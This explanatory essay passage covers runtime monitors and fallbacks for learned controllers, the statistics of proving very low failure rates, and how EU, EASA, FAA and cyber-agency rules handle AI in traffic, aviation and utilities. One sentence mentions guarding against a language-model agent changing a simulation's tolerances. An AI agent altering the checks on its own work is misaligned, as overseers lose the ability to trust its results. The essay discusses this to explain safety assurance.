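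Limits can also conflict. Luo and colleagues found that their controller sometimes had no permitted action, and that the old rules were taking actions forbidden to the learned controller. They worked with Trane, which supplied the building controls, to loosen the limits. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller hands control back to the old rules when no action is safe. Loosening a limit may be right if it was stricter than safety required, but someone who only wants fewer interruptions could loosen one that is needed for safety.

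A monitor may also keep switching back and forth, which engineers call chattering. If the train's monitor brakes at 389 metres and returns control at 390, the high-performance controller may speed up and trigger the brakes again. Requiring a 450-metre gap before returning control would prevent most of this. Frequent switching can also damage machinery, and the cooling trials allowed a chiller to turn on or off no more than once every two hours.

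### When stopping does harm

The train calculation treats a stationary train as safe. This is usually correct, but if there is a fire on board, passengers may be better off at the next station than in a tunnel. A driverless car stopped in a junction can block an ambulance, as happened in San Francisco, but a monitor designed only to prevent collisions would classify that stop as a success.

Engineers can add a rule against blocking the junction, but then the monitor has to act sooner. It should let the car enter only if there is room on the far side and the fallback could drive it there without help from a remote assistant. The car's last chance to stop safely is now at the stop line, much as the train's was 350 metres from the other train. A car stopped there still blocks a lane, and on a narrow street it may have nowhere to pull over.

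Other processes can't stop. Servers keep producing heat, so Google's fallback has to go on cooling them. The F-16's system levels the wings and climbs, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. If the pilot were still unconscious, the aircraft would need another fallback that could fly home and land.

Such a fallback has to be far more reliable than one that only stops the process. Suppose a fallback fails at random about once in 10,000 hours of use. The chance of a failure is about one in 600,000 during the minute it needs to stop a train, but about one in 1,000 if it has to fly an aircraft for ten hours. The aircraft fallback also has to cope with whatever weather and traffic it meets, which makes it harder to keep simple enough to verify.

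For some tasks, nobody has a simple check. A guard can keep DeBardeleben's language-model agent from changing a simulation's tolerances, but confirming that the finished simulation is physically correct may take as much expertise as running it.

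## How much reliability can be shown, and what regulators require

A guard limits the harm a learned controller can do, but an authority deciding whether to install the pair also needs to know how often they will fail dangerously together. Engineers usually express the answer in the terms of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and for equipment that works continuously each level is a range of dangerous failures per hour:

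| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show the upper limit | The same for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |

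A different scale, failures per demand, applies to equipment that acts once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown. The manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs gives the limit as one dangerous failure in 1,000 demands for SIL 3 and one in 10,000 for SIL 4.

The target for a critical system on civil aircraft is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a strict rate that makes sense given the size of a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure in a given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

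### The rule of three

The last two columns of the table come from a short calculation. If a system fails at random with probability p in each hour, the chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−pn) = 0.05

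pn = 3.0

p = 3/n

After n hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the system would probably have failed by now. The probability that the true rate is below 3/n also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test, so it may not be 95 per cent.

To show a failure rate of one in 10 million per hour, the tester needs 30 million hours without a failure. One unit would take about 3,400 years to run that long. The 67 sign controllers on Interstate 24 would take 51 years between them. A single failure in that time would raise the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and lengthen the test to 81 years.

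In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

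Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. The uncertainty in a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent needs 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common, so a few million failure-free miles can be enough to show that their rates are below a limit. This is why the Waymo studies could provide a good deal of evidence about injuries but little about deaths.

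Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, almost reaching Kalra and Paddock's first figure of 275 million. But that figure applies only if the miles include no deaths, whoever is to blame, because the human rate counts every death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. The formula is also valid only if every mile tests the same system, and Waymo has changed its software many times.

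### Why a long record can be thin evidence

The formula also assumes that each hour of operation is an independent trial, but the 67 controllers on Interstate 24 run the same policy on the same road in the same weather. Suppose the policy fails in ice storms, which come about once in ten years and affect all 67 controllers at once. A one-year trial would count as 67 years of operation, but it would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including an ice storm, whereas 67 separate years would almost certainly include one.

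Successive decisions also overlap, because when a queue lasts an hour, each controller near it makes 120 decisions about nearly the same traffic. As evidence of reliability, getting all 120 right is closer to one success than to 120. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this kind of dependence by replacing the assumption of independent trials with a model in which one failure can make the next more or less likely.

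The record may also leave out what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger, and many logs record only that it failed. They found that assessors who tried to use such logs cautiously could still make dangerously optimistic claims. Classifying the failures is also difficult, because analysts have to simulate what would have happened if the car hadn't braked.

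Software updates do the most to weaken an operating record as evidence of reliability. Under the strict rule in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a claim only about the version tested. If the Interstate 24 team retrained its policy every month, each version would collect about 49,000 hours. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of one failure in 16,000 hours, six times the limit even for SIL 1. Most updates improve software, but a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time.

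Moving an unchanged controller to a new place has a similar effect, because its failure rate depends on the conditions it operates in. A controller with a clean record in Tennessee, for example, has operated in few blizzards, so its record is little evidence of how it would handle them.

### The case against relying on tests

Two papers from 1993 argued that the problem is one of principle as well as cost. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions and calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see it fail. The wait was 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

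They then asked whether testers could extrapolate from the faults they had already found and repaired. In one earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fault was removed and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard. Because each fault appears more rarely than the one before, the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

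Running several different programs and taking a vote does not solve the problem either. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, any two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely produce no joint failure, and the testers would conclude that the programs were independent. They would then overestimate the whole system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Butler and Finelli disliked both of the alternatives they saw, which were to accept lower targets or to give up measuring reliability by experiment.

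Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from the other side and asked what a clean record predicts. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, they derived:

chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of hours the system has run so far without failure. After 1,000 such hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even, and the chance of a million more is about 0.1 per cent. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the system must already have run for a billion hours without failure.

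Real testing has shown diminishing returns, because testers find the common faults first and the remaining ones rarely cause errors. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of a military command system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

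### Simulation and staged release

Butler and Finelli allowed for an exception when a system makes decisions slowly, because a test bench can run through those decisions much faster. They were writing about flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second, but a motorway sign needs a decision only twice a minute. Over thirty million hours, one sign needs 3.6 billion decisions, which a computer could simulate in 42 days at a thousandth of a second each.

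In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. Their doubts were now about the test equipment and the means of judging whether each answer is right. If one hour in 100,000 contains a situation that the simulator leaves out, and the policy fails in a tenth of those hours, it fails once in a million hours. That is ten times the limit for SIL 3, and no amount of simulated driving would reveal it. Simulation is therefore good for finding faults in situations someone has thought of, but a failure-free record in simulation can't replace one from real operation.

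Releasing a system in stages limits exposure to it while its record is short. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 100,000 hours without failure has a 91 per cent chance of running another 10,000 without one. An authority could expand the system's use in steps of that size, each justified by the one before, and stop at the first serious failure. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar method for driverless cars, in which the assessor claims safety only for a limited period ahead and extends the claim as experience accumulates. However, the people on the road during the early stages carry most of the risk, usually without having been asked.

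### Evidence from before the test

No company puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much this earlier evidence is worth. Their assessor begins with some confidence that the cars meet an ambitious goal, 100 times fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. To be cautious, the calculation assumes that cars which miss the goal are only just worse than the human rate, since those are the hardest to catch. Each clean mile then shifts the odds slightly:

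odds after n clean miles = odds before × e^(n(p − g))

Here p is the human death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and g is the goal. An assessor who starts 90 per cent confident has odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95 per cent. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts 10 per cent confident needs 476 million miles.

The same method also gives the number of miles an updated version must drive. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the company is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs 19 million more. If the company is only 80 per cent sure, the new version needs 170 million, more than twice what the old one needed. This figure is higher because the company started with 90 per cent confidence in the old version's design, but for the new one it has only the weaker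 claim that it is probably no worse.

The argument then depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would justify 92 per cent. But a project counts as a success only if its product met the goal, and establishing that for all ten would take the testing that the assessor hopes to avoid.

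A guard simple enough to verify is a more promising source of confidence. If it stops 999 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, the controller can issue one every 10,000 hours and the pair will still meet the SIL 3 limit. Showing that the controller meets that rate takes 30,000 hours without a dangerous command, which the 67 controllers could log in 19 days. Testers would also have to show that the guard stops 3,000 varied dangerous commands without a miss.

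This calculation would not hold if the guard and the controller shared inputs, as on I-24. If both rely on a faulty detector, the guard will miss the dangerous commands it is meant to catch, even if engineers have formally proved its program correct. Still, this is the only one of the four replies that makes it feasible to show in an ordinary trial that a system meets a demanding target, and engineers can improve it by giving the guard its own sensors.

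According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. In practice, the standard relies on stricter working methods at each higher level. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that engineers using the standard still didn't agree on what following those methods shows about the finished system.

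### European rules for traffic and utilities

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The supplier of such a system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records and logs, and achieve "appropriate" accuracy and robustness, but the Act sets no maximum failure rate. For these traffic and utility systems, the supplier checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

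These duties were to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before the deadline. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

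It is less clear which traffic controllers the duties will cover. A recital to the 2024 Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A program that detects pedestrians and holds the red light for them would fit that description. A learned policy that chooses which lights turn green might not, because the junction can't run without it, even though a bad policy could do more harm. The definition in the Act itself is broader and covers any component whose failure endangers people. The European Commission issued draft guidelines on classification at about the same time as the Omnibus, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

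The Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stop it in a safe state. The authority using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and power. The Act also mentions automation bias. It doesn't specify how many people are needed or how fast they must respond, which was the difficulty in San Francisco.

The law requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But for a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the supplier planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial. Its control policy could therefore keep changing for years under the first assessment, even though failure-free hours from the first month would be weak statistical evidence about its later behaviour.

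### Aviation

Aviation keeps its own regulators. Under the Omnibus, the AI Act's requirements "shall be taken into account" when the EU writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Act's duties therefore apply to an airline or an air traffic service only through those later rules.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposals for AI in aviation in November 2025. They cover AI that assists a person or works in a team with one, and leave more independent systems for later. Developers would have to define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and test how well the trained model handles new data. These requirements suit a program that learns from labelled examples, such as one that recognises runways in camera images, because testers can compare its answers with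 the right ones. The proposals don't yet cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train the Interstate 24 policy, where there is often no single right answer to compare with.

The FAA set out its approach in a July 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, which is not a regulation. The agency intends to work within existing aviation rules and begin with uses where failure would matter least. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Earlier test results can still apply to learned AI, but learning AI would need continuing checks. The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, partly because this obscures who is responsible for it.

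Existing rules for aircraft software are hard to apply to neural networks. They require developers to trace the code to written requirements and test it thoroughly, with more rigour where failure could be catastrophic, but nobody can trace one of a network's million numbers to a requirement. Littlewood and Strigini had already criticised this system for ordinary software, because the authorities demanded an extremely low failure rate, accepted that nobody could demonstrate it, and certified the software on other grounds. Defenders of the system replied that if the failure rate can't be demonstrated, certifying on other grounds is sensible. Airliners' good safety record supports their view, but that record comes from conservative designs that changed slowly, and a network retrained every month would have no such history.

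Much of this applies to equipment on aircraft. But the FAA both operates air traffic software such as SMART and judges whether it is safe, which helps explain why lawmakers asked outside auditors to examine its testing.

### Industrial control

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its Australian counterpart, with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain, published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs power stations, waterworks and factories. The guidance is voluntary and advises operators to first consider whether they need AI, to test it away from the live plant, to monitor it afterwards, and to keep a way of running the process without it.

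The agencies want a person to stay in the loop for decisions that affect safety, and they hold people responsible for the safety of the plant. They say language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these settings. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system a route back in. An operator who followed this advice could use the AI only for recommendations. Google's learned cooling controller sends its commands straight to the equipment, so that design would need a good justification under this advice, though its local safety limits and its fallback to fixed rules are what the agencies ask for.

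### Four sets of requirements compared

| | Evidence | Who must be able to intervene | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supplier's own assessment, records and tests | Trained staff of the organisation using the system | Supplier and user face fines; other laws decide compensation |
| EASA proposals | Evidence on data, training and performance within set operating conditions | The person the AI assists or works with | Aviation law, unchanged |
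| FAA roadmap | Existing aviation methods, extended step by step | Depends on the use | People and organisations, never the AI |
| Cyber agencies' principles | Tests away from the plant, then monitoring | Plant operators | The plant's owners and operators |

None of the four settles who compensates an injured person. In the EU, a new product liability directive partly settles this for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim against the maker of a defective controller without proving negligence. The maker can also be liable for a defect it introduced in an update. If the technical evidence is too complex for the injured person to prove a defect, a court may presume one. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025.

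A claimant still has to show that the AI controller was defective, and one that performs as well as its maker promised may not be. If a learned signal controller gives pedestrians too little time because the road authority specified ten seconds, the claim is probably against the authority, under national law. In the United States, people harmed by a federal air traffic controller's negligence sue the government, which is immune for many policy decisions. A court might find that a manager was negligent in accepting a bad reroute, but that the agency's decision to adopt the software was policy. The injured person could then recover only for the manager's mistake.

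### No agreed test for a learned controller

Learned controllers lack the established route to approval that fixed-rule equipment has, though Littlewood and Strigini doubt how much that route shows about reliability. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly to recommend against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Car makers can now use ISO/PAS 8800, which Salako and Muhammad describe as a framework for arguing that AI in a vehicle is safe, but it leaves the developer to choose the evidence and doesn't apply to signals or warehouses.

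The gap is widest for controllers trained by reinforcement learning and for language models with access to control software. EASA has postponed dealing with reinforcement learning, and the cyber agencies would keep language models out of safety decisions entirely. The AI Act covers both kinds of system if they count as safety components, but requires only that they perform appropriately for their purpose. Suppose two suppliers offer a city the same kind of learned signal controller in 2028, one with 300 hours of trials on real streets and the other with 30,000. Both could complete the required assessment, and the city would have no official figure to compare either record against.
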